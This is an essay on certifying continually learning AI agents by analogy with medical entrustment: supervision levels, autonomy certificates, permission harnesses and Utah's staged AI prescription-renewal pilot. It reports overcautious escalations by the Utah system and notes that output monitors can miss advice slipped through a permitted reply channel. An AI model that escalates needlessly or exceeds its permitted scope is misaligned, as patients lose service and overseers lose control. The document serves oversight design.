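# Certifying AI systems that keep learning on the job, on the model of medical entrustment

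## How medicine hands over responsibility, and what it means for an AI system to keep learning

In medical training, entrustment means letting trainees do clinical work with less supervision as evidence builds that they can do it safely. Supervisors grant this freedom one task at a time and can take it back. Under the same model, an AI agent (a program, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using other software) would earn permission for particular tasks through supervised work, and would keep it only while the evidence held. The idea appeals because some AI systems keep changing after people start using them, which makes a single examination beforehand a poor fit, and because medicine has long had to decide how much to allow people who are still learning.

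### One trainee, four permissions

A student in the United States who wants to become an obstetrician spends four years in medical school after college and earns an MD or a DO, the two American medical degrees. Neither degree entitles her to practise. She then enters a residency, several years of hospital training under senior doctors, and most states issue her a permit that is valid only within that programme.

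Her licence comes from a state medical board. According to *About Physician Licensure*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards, every board requires at least one year of residency (some require two or three) and a pass in a national examination, which she takes in parts from medical school onwards. The boards also ask about her health, her work history and any criminal convictions. American states license doctors for all of medicine, whatever their specialty, so a new obstetrician's licence covers eye surgery as fully as childbirth. She renews her licence every year or two, and in nearly all states she has to show that she has kept up her education.

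Specialists are certified by separate boards, 24 of which belong to the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS). ABMS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the usual conditions: a residency of three to seven years, letters from the programme director or faculty vouching for the doctor, an unrestricted licence, and a pass in the board's examination. Doctors don't need this certificate to get a licence, but most American doctors hold one, partly, as FSMB notes, because of what hospitals expect when they grant privileges.

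Privileges are a hospital's permission for a named doctor to do named procedures there, so they are much more specific than a licence or a board certificate. CMS's *Requirements for Hospital Medical Staff Privileging* (2004), a memorandum from the federal agency that runs Medicare to hospital inspectors, describes the procedure. A hospital lists what most of its obstetricians do, for example. Its medical staff must then examine whether a particular obstetrician can do each item, strike out the ones she cannot, and send a recommendation to the governing body, which alone can grant the privileges. A licence or a board certificate does not by itself entitle her to any item on the list. The hospital also cannot give her privileges for an operation it does not offer, however good she is at it. The staff must repeat the appraisal at least every 24 months. The 2026 standards in the *Hospital Crosswalk*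 from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, keep the central rule that privileges may never depend solely on specialty certification.

The supervisor's daily decision about how closely to supervise a trainee starts earlier in the trainee's career than any of these and recurs far more often. ACGME, which accredits American residencies, sets out three levels of supervision in its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026). The supervisor may be in the room (direct supervision), elsewhere but immediately available (indirect supervision), or available to review the case and comment afterwards (oversight). A first-year resident starts under direct supervision. After that, the level depends on the patient as well as the resident, and can go up as well as down. A resident who has managed a dozen straightforward births with her supervisor down the corridor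 may have the supervisor beside her for the next one because that patient is sicker.

The evidence becomes more specific as the permissions narrow. The licence is based on examinations and years of training. The supervisor's decision, at its best, is based on having recently watched the resident work with similar patients.

### Why years and examinations fell short

Well into the late twentieth century, specialty training was based mostly on time served. According to *Resident perceptions of Competency-Based Medical Education*, North American bodies such as the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada historically required trainees to complete a set number of years, pass the specialty examinations, and have their programme director confirm that they were ready.

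Years of training are a poor measure of practice, and limits on working hours have made them a worse one, because a residency of the same length now includes less time with patients. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* criticizes the common practice of assigning responsibility by year of training, because trainees learn at different speeds. Examinations have a different weakness, since they take place away from the ward. Olle ten Cate and David Taylor, in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (2020), accept knowledge tests and simulations as supporting evidence but hold that neither can replace assessment during real work. The director's word can be unreliable too. *Coaching and Individualized Learning in Competency-Based Medical Education* (2026) cites reports from leaders of medical schools and residencies that they had graduated trainees whom they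 would not trust to look after their own families. These reports don't measure how common the problem is, but they come from the people who vouch for trainees.

Medical colleges first tried to list everything a competent doctor should be able to do. *Bringing competencies closer to day-to-day clinical work through entrustable professional activities* (Ten Cate, Tobin and Stokes, 2017) traces how worries about patient safety pushed them towards detailed frameworks, such as Canada's CanMEDS, which break a doctor's competence into roles, specific competencies and milestones. Critics found the lists cumbersome. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017) reports a deeper criticism, that medical competence is more than the sum of separate competencies. A supervisor can give a resident good marks for knowledge,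 communication and teamwork and still not know whether to leave her alone with a woman in labour.

In 2005, Ten Cate, who works on medical education at University Medical Center Utrecht, proposed a way around this problem. He wanted assessors to ask whether they would trust a person with a particular task, instead of whether the person was competent. This question is about future work, whereas a mark records what a trainee has already done. A supervisor who decides to trust a trainee is judging how she will do with patients she has not yet met, and those patients bear the risk if the judgment is wrong. Holzhausen and colleagues borrow the organisational psychologist Roger Mayer's definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, which fits this situation well.

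Ten Cate, Tobin and Stokes think the trust question may get more reliable answers from supervisors than the old one, and they cite one study from anaesthesia to support this. They reason that busy clinicians usually have a good enough sense of whom they can leave alone, whereas many struggle to score isolated competencies. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (2026) raises the worry that different supervisors can have different gut feelings about learners in roughly similar situations. Ten Cate's question leaves that subjectivity in place, but it ties the judgement to a specific piece of work, so two supervisors who disagree are at least disagreeing about the same thing.

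Medical training also still depends partly on time. *Use of graded responsibility and common entrustment considerations* (2020), a survey of emergency medicine residencies in the United States, found that they still relied heavily on it. Canada's reform of specialty training settled on a compromise, described in *Competence By Design* (2024), in which programmes treat time as a resource for learning and no longer as the criterion for finishing. Even ten Cate, Tobin and Stokes concede that a minimum period will always be necessary, because hospitals need residents to fill their rosters.

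### Entrustable professional activities

The task in ten Cate's question is called an entrustable professional activity, or EPA. It is a unit of professional work, such as "managing patients with cataract", that a programme can hand to a trainee to do unsupervised once she has shown the necessary competence. A full description of an EPA has eight parts, one of which sets out which of five levels of supervision the programme expects at each stage of training. Ten Cate and Taylor apply the idea to tasks as small as a student nurse taking a patient's temperature and recording it without anyone double-checking.

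An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a piece of work, whereas a competency is an ability of the person doing it. Educators keep confusing the two, and Ten Cate and Taylor apologise for not having explained the difference well enough. They give the example of removing a gallbladder. Calling that a competency hides the abilities the surgeon needs, which include manual skill, judgement and perhaps the ability to talk a patient through the choice. Ten Cate, Tobin and Stokes compare an EPA with driving a car. The assessor wants to see the learner use knowledge, skill and reactions to danger together, and asks which of them is missing only if the learner is not ready.

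The test of a real EPA is that the work, in ten Cate and Taylor's phrase, "does not have to be checked again". They apply this test to ranking the possible diagnoses after seeing a patient, a task that some medical schools set. If a supervisor always reviews the student's list before anyone acts on it, the exercise is valuable, but nobody has entrusted the student with anything. The same is true of an AI system when a doctor confirms every one of its drafts, however accurate they are.

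Holzhausen and colleagues describe a supervisor deciding how closely to supervise a senior medical student who is about to take a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. She can sit in, or she can let the student go alone and judge from his account afterwards. If the patient were a man of 49 who also had chest pain, she might well decide differently about the same student. This is ad hoc entrustment, which covers one task on one occasion and sets no precedent. A supervisor may also give an urgent job to an inexperienced trainee simply because nobody else is around. *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training* (ten Cate, Hart and colleagues, 2016) identifies four kinds of influence on such decisions besides the trainee's own characteristics: the supervisor, the situation, the task, and the relationship between trainee and supervisor.

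Summative entrustment grants standing permission. Ten Cate and Taylor give the example of an obstetrics resident in a general hospital whose programme has cleared her for complex deliveries without supervision, so she no longer has to ask each time. Because the permission covers future patients, it needs stronger evidence than a supervisor's hunch, so a committee weighs observations from many occasions and several sources. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* likens the result to a licence restricted to a single entrustable professional activity (EPA). Ten Cate and Taylor add that if the resident moves to a referral centre that takes only the most complicated cases, she may need closer supervision for a while, even though her clearance hasn't changed.

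Practice lags behind the scheme. *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* reports that formal assessment in North America uses only ad hoc entrustment, while summative decisions are becoming the main focus in the Netherlands. A summative decision may also have no legal force, and *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016) says that its success depends on whether regulators, insurers and patients come to accept that a doctor still in training can take full responsibility for specific tasks.

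### What can change in a deployed AI system

An AI agent in the same hospital might read scans, look up the patient's earlier images and draft a report for the radiologist. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for medical imaging, describes such a system as six interacting parts: perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tool use, and reflection on the results of its actions. Engineers can alter several of these without changing the central model. Learning after deployment therefore covers any change in a deployed system that alters its behaviour, including changes that nobody would call learning in a person.

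The developer can retrain the system on new scans. This adjusts the neural network's weights, the numbers set by training that its behaviour depends on. The same weights serve many tasks, so retraining the system to read chest scans can also change how it handles other work.

The agent can accumulate memory by keeping notes on past cases and corrections, which it may read when a new case comes in. Its weights don't change, but after a thousand corrections from one radiologist it may draft quite differently from a fresh copy. Some agents also store skills, which are procedures, often pieces of code, that worked once and can be reused. A flaw in a stored skill recurs every time the agent uses it.

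The hospital or the vendor can edit the agent's instructions, the standing text that defines its job and limits, or give it new tools. Zhu and colleagues argue that connecting a medical agent to another specialist model or archive often improves its readiness more than another round of training. This is their judgement in a survey, not an experimental result. If a new connection can improve an agent that much, it can presumably change its conduct just as much, and a reviewer who compared only the weights before and after would find no difference.

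The provider can also replace the underlying model. A hospital or software firm often rents its model from another company, which may retire one version and offer the next. The product can keep its name, instructions and stored notes after the switch, even though a new model interprets those instructions and notes.

It matters who makes the change. When a developer retrains a system or a provider swaps its model, somebody knows the date. Memory and stored skills build up case by case as the agent works, and no one decides when it has become a different agent. Zhu and colleagues call the fully self-improving clinical agent an aspirational frontier and not yet a solved capability. That is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary maintenance, such as editing an instruction or installing a new model version, can also change the agent.

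An agent can also do worse without changing, because its surroundings have changed. For example, the hospital may buy a new scanner or take over a clinic whose patients are older and sicker. The agent is then in the same position as the obstetrics resident when she arrived at the referral centre, but it may not notice that the cases are harder or ask for help, as she can. Zhu and colleagues list drift across sites and scanners among the constraints of real clinical settings that static accuracy scores never reveal.

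A certificate applies to the system that examiners tested, which may differ from the one now in use. Medicine has a milder form of this problem. Doctors lose skills they don't use, and ten Cate and Taylor want the description of each EPA to state how long the permission should last without practice. But a doctor mostly changes slowly, and she remains one person whom her colleagues see at work. An AI agent can change over a weekend, in every hospital that uses it, and keep its name. The new version may be better at the task the examiners tested but also more likely to continue where the old version would have stopped and asked. The earlier tests would then support a permission only for the old version.

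## Defining the task and the level of supervision

Someone has to write down what a permission covers before anyone can gather evidence for it. In medicine, that document is the full description of an EPA, though ten Cate and Taylor find that people often treat the title as the full description. They recommend that the description have eight parts, each meant to prevent a different mistake.

### The eight parts of an EPA description

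The title should read like an entry in a job description, such as "Assessing patients using echocardiography". "Patients" is plural because the permission covers every patient who will need that scan. Titles should also avoid alternatives. Ten Cate and Taylor object to "Give or receive a patient handover" because a clearance should hold for everything in the title, and the "or" leaves unclear which of the two tasks the trainee has shown they can do.

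The specification and limitations come next. They work like the inclusion and exclusion criteria of a clinical trial, and prevent two people from reading the same clearance differently. In robotic surgery, which lacked them, nobody had settled whether a certificate should cover many operations or only specific ones, and surgeons who had taken a voluntary course or some coaching could use the robot as they saw fit.

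The specification also has to describe a whole task that a person could carry out alone. Clearing a trainee to inject the local anaesthetic before an operation frees nobody for other work if the surgeon has to be there anyway. A whole task can still be small, as with the student nurse and the thermometer. The rule that entrusted work must not need rechecking exists for a similar reason. While a supervisor corrects every piece of work before it reaches a patient, the results reflect how well the two do together and are weak evidence of how well the trainee would do alone.

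The third part lists the risks if the task goes wrong. Ten Cate and Taylor added it to earlier versions of the scheme because assessors tend to think about how a decision will affect the trainee and forget the patients she will treat later. When there is little evidence against a struggling trainee, assessors pass her by default. For cataract surgery, the list includes retinal detachment and infection inside the eye, as well as anxiety and needless cost. A supervisor can discuss the list with a trainee before clearing her to do the task, and can also ask, "What will you do when you don't know what to do?"

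The description then names the competency domains that matter most, so that assessors don't judge technical skill alone. In one sample grid, communication is necessary for requesting an organ donation, while medical expertise is only useful. Next, the description lists the required knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience, mainly so that trainees know what their supervisors expect. The list may include a minimum number of procedures, but nobody should infer skill from that number. Attitudes such as integrity also belong in the list, although they usually apply to many tasks.

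The sixth part specifies which sources of information are needed, and how much from each, so that a permission doesn't rest on one good day or one generous supervisor. For most of its smaller EPAs, the medical school in Utrecht requires two recent satisfactory discussions and two recent satisfactory observations. Ten Cate and Taylor treat such numbers as guidelines because they have seen committees make worse decisions by just adding up the counts.

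The seventh part gives the supervision level the programme expects at each stage of training. Trainees ahead of that plan can ask for promotion, and those behind it can get help. The last part is an expiry period for people who stop doing the task. The authors compare a new graduate, "somewhat disrespectfully", to a new car whose guarantee runs out.

Ten Cate and Taylor want a clearance earned in one hospital to count in comparable ones. But competence includes being able to work in a particular place, and a newcomer doesn't yet know the equipment, the patients or whom to call, so the obstetrics resident may need closer supervision at the referral centre. Ten Cate and Taylor don't expect each description to include a rule about supervising newcomers; they assume that hospitals will apply one to any complex task. Hospitals have no such custom for a newly arrived AI agent, so its description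 would have to include the rule to protect patients.

### Five levels of supervision

At level 1 the trainee may watch but not do the task. At level 2 she does it with the supervisor in the room, and at level 3 with the supervisor elsewhere but quickly available. At level 4 she works unsupervised, and at level 5 she supervises more junior trainees.

A trainee has a separate supervision level for each task. Ten Cate and Taylor, for example, chart the levels of an imaginary trainee, Jones, for four tasks over four years. Early in the third year, Jones supervises others at one task and does another alone, but still needs a supervisor within reach for the third and in the room for the fourth. The average of these levels is 3.5, which doesn't correspond to any practical supervision arrangement.

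Like ten Cate's original question, the levels concern the trainee's future work. *Scales, numbers, and words to support entrustment decisions about trainees* treats them as recommendations about how much supervision to give. An occupational therapy programme, described in *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, asks its teachers how they would assign the task if they supervised the same trainee again in a similar situation.

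The setting can limit a trainee's level, regardless of ability. *Bridging the gap* describes emergency departments that require constant supervision of first-year doctors, so even the best of them may be unable to reach level 4 that year. Programmes also subdivide levels when five are too few. The scale for radiation technologists in Taiwan in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* splits level 3 by whether the supervisor checks every item, only key items, or key items when needed. These distinctions suit software well, because people mostly supervise it by checking its output.

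### Entrustment scales for AI tools

The idea of putting AI tools on such a scale began in medical education. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan, ten Cate and colleagues (2025) proposed an AI-specific entrustment scale for jobs such as screening applications to medical school or judging the quality of written feedback. They would judge a tool, for a given task, on its ability, its integrity (transparency and honesty) and its benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). *AI, Automation Bias, and Social Accountability in Medical Education* quotes them as adding that the decision also depends on the context, on the accountability of the user, and on the relationship between the AI, its developers and its users. Like Jones, a tool would therefore have a level only for a particular task in a particular context.

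Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, build on this proposal but rank educational functions instead of tools. Level 0 covers what AI should not do at present, such as deciding on its own who passes. The levels above it cover clerical help, study aids, simulated patients and coaching, help with designing courses and examinations, and, at level 5, support for serious decisions such as those of a competency committee. They order the levels by how much damage an unreviewed error would do. Level 5 functions therefore need the most oversight, including local validation, an audit trail, an accountable person and a route for appeals.

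The preprint *SCALES-AI* proposes another scale from 0 to 5, for AI tools in emergency medicine education. Its top level is "full autonomy for low-stakes tasks", whereas level 5 on Patil and colleagues' scale calls for the closest supervision of the most consequential work. Both groups based their scales on entrustment and wrote for medical educators.

Patil and colleagues also think the comparison with trainees has limits. A trainee learns from her supervisor and bears moral responsibility for the outcome, they argue, while an AI system does neither and may get worse without warning when someone updates the model. They are right about accountability, but their claim that AI systems don't learn from supervisors is too broad, since some agents keep notes on the corrections they receive.

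### Autonomy levels and certificates

For agents outside medicine, the best-known counterpart of the five supervision levels is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the user's role. Its running example is a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

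At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and asks the agent for a summary or a search term. At level 2 the user and the agent are collaborators who divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the research, asks for advice, and takes requests for changes, but the user can no longer step in and do the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read a log and shut the agent off in an emergency.

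The model, its tools and its surroundings stay the same throughout the example. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make independently of the agent's capability. Developers can make a very capable agent stop for approval at every step, or let an agent that can only use a calculator run all day without supervision.

The paper then proposes autonomy certificates. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent, with a particular model, instructions and tools, may operate in a particular environment. An independent body would issue it, which could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and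 no higher. The issuing body would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or argument. A change to the agent or its environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to reapply, perhaps by a faster route if the change is minor.

When a committee clears a resident for level 4, it judges her good enough to work unsupervised. A level 3 autonomy certificate would certify only that an agent will consult its user as designed, and the agent could meet that standard while doing poor work. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an autonomy case doesn't prove safety, and suggest including it in a broader safety case. A hospital would need evidence both that the agent stops to consult when it should and that the work it does between consultations is sound.

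The test they sketch for determining an agent's level blurs their own distinction between autonomy and capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. Otherwise, a standby user helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches that rate. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on its capability. An agent that could proceed alone but normally asks first might be rated level 5. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of agent evaluations, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so this problem is widespread.

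In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil criticize Feng and colleagues for giving no procedure for assessing an agent's abilities or the consequences of its mistakes. They propose two five-level scales. Reviewers first rate what the agent can do, which sets a ceiling on what it may be permitted to do. They then choose its permitted level, considering risk, whether people can undo its actions, and who will answer for them. People can usually undo a coding agent's changes, but not commands sent to a chemical plant. ExxonMobil has deliberately kept one capable data-engineering agent below its ceiling, just as a rule in medicine can keep a gifted first-year doctor under supervision.

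### What a level measures

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) makes the closest clinical proposal to staged entrustment. At level 1, the system watches for discrepancies and raises alerts. Once it has proved reliable, it may move to level 2, where it recommends and prioritises but people review everything it produces. At level 3, which requires "convincing confirmation" of safe and stable behaviour, it may act directly in a few defined uses under continued supervision. The paper's description of the levels does not specify how much confirmation is enough. Utah has put its own three-phase scheme for AI prescribing into practice.

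Zhu and colleagues also sort medical agents into three levels, but at their level 3 an agent runs an entire clinical workflow with minimal oversight, from checking the quality of a scan to scheduling the follow-up. The two groups published within months of each other. A vendor could truthfully advertise "level 3" under one scheme to a hospital that interprets the term under the other.

| Scheme | What rises with the level | What level 3 means |
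|---|---|---|
| Ten Cate and Taylor | The supervisor's distance | The trainee works with a supervisor quickly available |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's withdrawal | The agent does most of the work and consults the user |
| Zheng and colleagues (permission scale) | The authority an organisation grants | The agent carries out multi-step work that people approve, can reverse or can mitigate |
| Patil and colleagues | The damage from an unreviewed error | AI plays patients or coaches students |
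| Zabolotnii and colleagues | The actions open to the system | The system acts directly in a few defined uses, still supervised |
| Zhu and colleagues | The agent's independence from clinicians | The agent runs whole workflows with minimal oversight |

Suppose an agent answers patients' messages about their test results. It often asks the patient what she wants to know, but sends its replies without a clinician reading them, which puts it at level 4 on the medical scale. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, here the patient. Because the agent keeps consulting her, it might count as level 3 or even level 2 on their scale, although nobody with medical training is involved. Their scale was not designed to track supervision by anyone other than the user.

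A single ladder may also be too simple. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes an agent's authority along several dimensions, such as its spending limits, the approvals it needs and whether it may delegate to other agents. One authority is lower than another only if it is no more permissive on any dimension and stricter on at least one, so many pairs can't be ranked. For example, if one agent may send replies about cholesterol but only draft those about thyroid tests, and another may do the reverse, neither has the higher level. Medical level 5 is hard to place on the ladder for a similar reason, since supervising other people is a different job from doing the task well. Shajari tested the software on only one simulated trading system, so the definition is more useful so far than the evidence that the software works.

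For certification, the most useful entry would be who checks what, and when. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which classified 8,532 registered studies of healthcare AI, comes close to this. It separates systems that run silently from those that advise clinicians, and divides the latter by whether the study's protocol requires human review. This classification shows what the staff had to do, which a level number alone often does not.

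### A description for an agent that answers messages

Occupational therapists already have a comparable EPA. Its description, mentioned above, covers giving patients health education and advice, and has all eight parts. A clinic could write a description for its message-answering agent along these lines, but its own committee would have to justify the limits.

1. *Title.* Answering patients' messages about routine test results.
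2. *Specification and limitations.* The agent reads the message, finds the result, and confirms that it is final and belongs to the sender. It explains what the test measures and how the result compares with the normal range and with earlier results, then sends the reply and files a copy. It passes anything outside its scope to the duty nurse. The permission covers adults, and blood counts, cholesterol, kidney and thyroid tests that a clinician has already seen. It excludes scans, biopsies, genetic tests, dangerously abnormal values, new symptoms, and any question about changing a medicine.
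3. *Risks in case of failure.* The agent may reassure a patient who is ill despite a normal result, miss the chest pain she mentions in her last line, reveal someone else's results, or frighten her over a trivial deviation. One faulty instruction can spoil hundreds of replies before anybody complains.
4. *Competency domains.* Medical expertise and communication are necessary. Collaboration matters for handovers, and professionalism for confidentiality.
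5. *Required knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience.* The agent needs the local laboratory's normal ranges, and the common reasons why a healthy result for one patient is worrying in another. It must write plainly and hand over when unsure. Its experience must include reviewed replies on every listed test, all produced by the version under consideration.
6. *Information sources.* The committee looks at nurses' corrections to drafts, a doctor's reading of randomly chosen replies against the full record, staged messages with urgent symptoms buried in them, and patients' complaints.
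7. *Supervision level by stage.* The agent first drafts replies that nobody sends, which is the nearest equivalent of level 1. Next, a nurse approves each reply before it goes out (level 2). The agent then sends replies only while a nurse is on call, and she reads them all the same day (level 3). Finally it sends them alone and the clinic audits a sample (level 4). Each type of test moves up separately.
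8. *Expiry.* The permission lapses after a year, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools, stored memory or laboratory changes in a way that could affect the replies.

This is a whole task because it includes the handover to the nurse. If a nurse sorted the messages first and gave the agent only the simple ones, the clinic could not tell from the agent's record whether it can spot a message that isn't simple. A nurse still reads everything until the last stage, so the clinic does not entrust the agent with the work until then.

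Software also has a precedent for setting a separate level for each type of test. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that receives permission separately for each skill. It starts by observing, then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, and works independently only after the evidence has improved and a named human has authorised the step. Weber and Taneja both work for the company behind the system, and their small pilot scored the quality of the agent's output but did not test whether its promotions to greater independence were sound.

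The rules on expiry change most when medical entrustment is applied to AI agents, because an agent's skills, unlike a doctor's, don't fade with disuse. Guidelines may go out of date while an agent is switched off, but an agent in daily use is more likely to have drifted from what the committee approved.

### Can a general-purpose agent have a task boundary?

One could object that the eight parts describe a boundary that does not exist in practice, because the model inside this agent could also book an appointment or draft a prescription. A trainee's tasks come from a profession that has long divided up its work, but a general-purpose agent can respond to whatever a message raises. For example, a patient who writes "Thanks, and can I stop the tablets now?" has already moved outside the agreed task.

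Medical boundaries are partly artificial too, since hospital committees draw them inside a much broader licence. Ten Cate and Taylor even accept a task title as vague as "general procedures of the physician", provided the specification lists what it contains. But people and AI agents have different reasons to stay within their boundaries. Shajari points out that professional judgement, supervision, career incentives and the prospect of punishment all restrain an employee who has the access to do something she shouldn't. Some of these restraints have software equivalents, such as making a second person's approval a required step. But an agent has no career to protect, and a hospital can't assume the agent will hold back in unusual circumstances.

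The hospital can instead build the boundary into software that sits between the agent and the clinical systems it uses, as *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes. In this design, each permitted "skill" has a card recording its purpose, patients, inputs, exclusions, evidence, known failures and required human review, which is close to an EPA description in machine-readable form. The agent may propose any step. The software then checks whether the skill is registered, whether the input falls within the range on which the skill was validated, and whether a clinician must confirm, and it blocks the step if a condition fails. For example, a skill that screens CT scans would not run on a scan taken with settings outside that range.

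In one respect this is stricter than medicine, where a hospital often relies on a surgeon to respect her own list of privileges. The message-answering agent could have access to four types of result and to the reply function, but not to the prescribing system. Xu and colleagues also carry over something like the rule about whole tasks. A combination of two skills needs its own validation, because skills that work separately may assume different patients or time periods. Their design remains largely untested. They specify nine skills for osteoporosis care but don't claim to have nine working modules.

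Such software controls actions much better than it controls words. It can stop the agent from cancelling a prescription, but the agent would send "yes, you can stop the tablets" through the same reply function as an answer about cholesterol. Shajari concedes that writing a requirement into a system's rules guarantees nothing if the system can't reliably observe or enforce it. To catch the advice about the tablets, a person or another model has to read the reply before the patient does, and either can miss it.

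## Utah's staged permissions for AI prescribing

In January 2026 people in Utah began asking an AI system to renew their prescriptions. A doctor checks each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the system does well enough, doctors will check renewals after they go out, and eventually they will check only a sample. The state has published contracts, rules for moving between stages and some early results, probably the fullest public record of staged permission for an AI system.

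The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, runs the programme. It signs "regulatory mitigation" agreements, under which the state temporarily sets aside a particular rule for one company's product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the profession must also sign, and an agreement is not an endorsement. The office names five companies with clinical pilots. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI may renew existing prescriptions, Nolla Health may treat acne, and Expect Fitness may design pelvic floor exercises. The August AI and Expect Fitness pilots had not started when ASCO AI in Oncology published *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* on 8 October 2026.

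### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. On 23 and 24 October 2025, the company and state officials signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which kept "draft" in its title. The contract allows Doctronic's AI system to issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and a patient can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician.

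The system may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190. Most are common long-term treatments, such as blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives, but the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It excludes controlled substances, which carry extra legal restrictions because people may misuse them.

A patient first creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the system reads the drug and dose and matches the name to hers. If it can't, it turns her away with an email address for technical support. Next it checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.

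The system then confirms how and why she takes the drug. It asks whether the drug is working, what side effects she has had, what else she takes, and whether she has new allergies or symptoms. It also asks about recent illnesses and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

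Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The system must hand over a case when information conflicts, when the patient may have a complication from the drug, or when the case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement does not specify those thresholds.

Supervision loosens in three phases:

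1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases each quarter, and review the whole system's performance and clinical outcomes once a year.

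The phases are close to the sequence of supervision levels in medical training, and the contract covers much of what an EPA description would: the task, its limits, the sources of evidence, the stages and an end date. It lacks the list of risks, which would have set out what could go wrong with each kind of drug. Mistakenly stopping a blood thinner is much more dangerous than mistakenly stopping an acne gel, yet the original contract moved every drug through the phases together.

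The contract also sets no figure that Doctronic must reach on any of the benchmarks it has to report. These benchmarks include how often its system approves renewals, how often doctors agree with the system, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Later phases add patient satisfaction and requests for a human.

### The study of 500 encounters

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites a study called *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* as evidence of its system's accuracy. The study, whose authors include both of the company's founders, compared the system with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%. The study found no clinical hallucinations, meaning findings or advice that the system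 had made up. Experts reviewed the cases in which the diagnoses differed and judged the system's performance superior in 36.1% of them, but the proposal doesn't include how often they preferred the clinician.

Those visits tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. An urgent-care patient usually arrives with a new complaint that needs a diagnosis, whereas a patient who wants a renewal already has a diagnosis and a drug. For a renewal, the doctor has to check whether anything has changed since the last prescription, such as the patient's kidney function or the other drugs she takes. A system could be good at diagnosing new complaints but miss these changes. The study is therefore supporting evidence from a related task, and the 250 reviewed patients provide the first direct evidence about renewals.

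### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months, and TechTarget reported the main percentages in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing about 72 and sent the other 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 65 of the 72 recommendations, or 91%. For the other 7 or so, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered about 19 of the 28 escalations appropriate and the other 9 overcautious.

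Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports a more favorable figure of 97%, the share of cases in which at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. Even so, for about 2% of requests, the system recommended a renewal that neither doctor would support on the information it had gathered.

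The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. The published five-month figures can't establish this, because a fair comparison would need second doctors to review a random sample of cases, including those the first doctor had approved.

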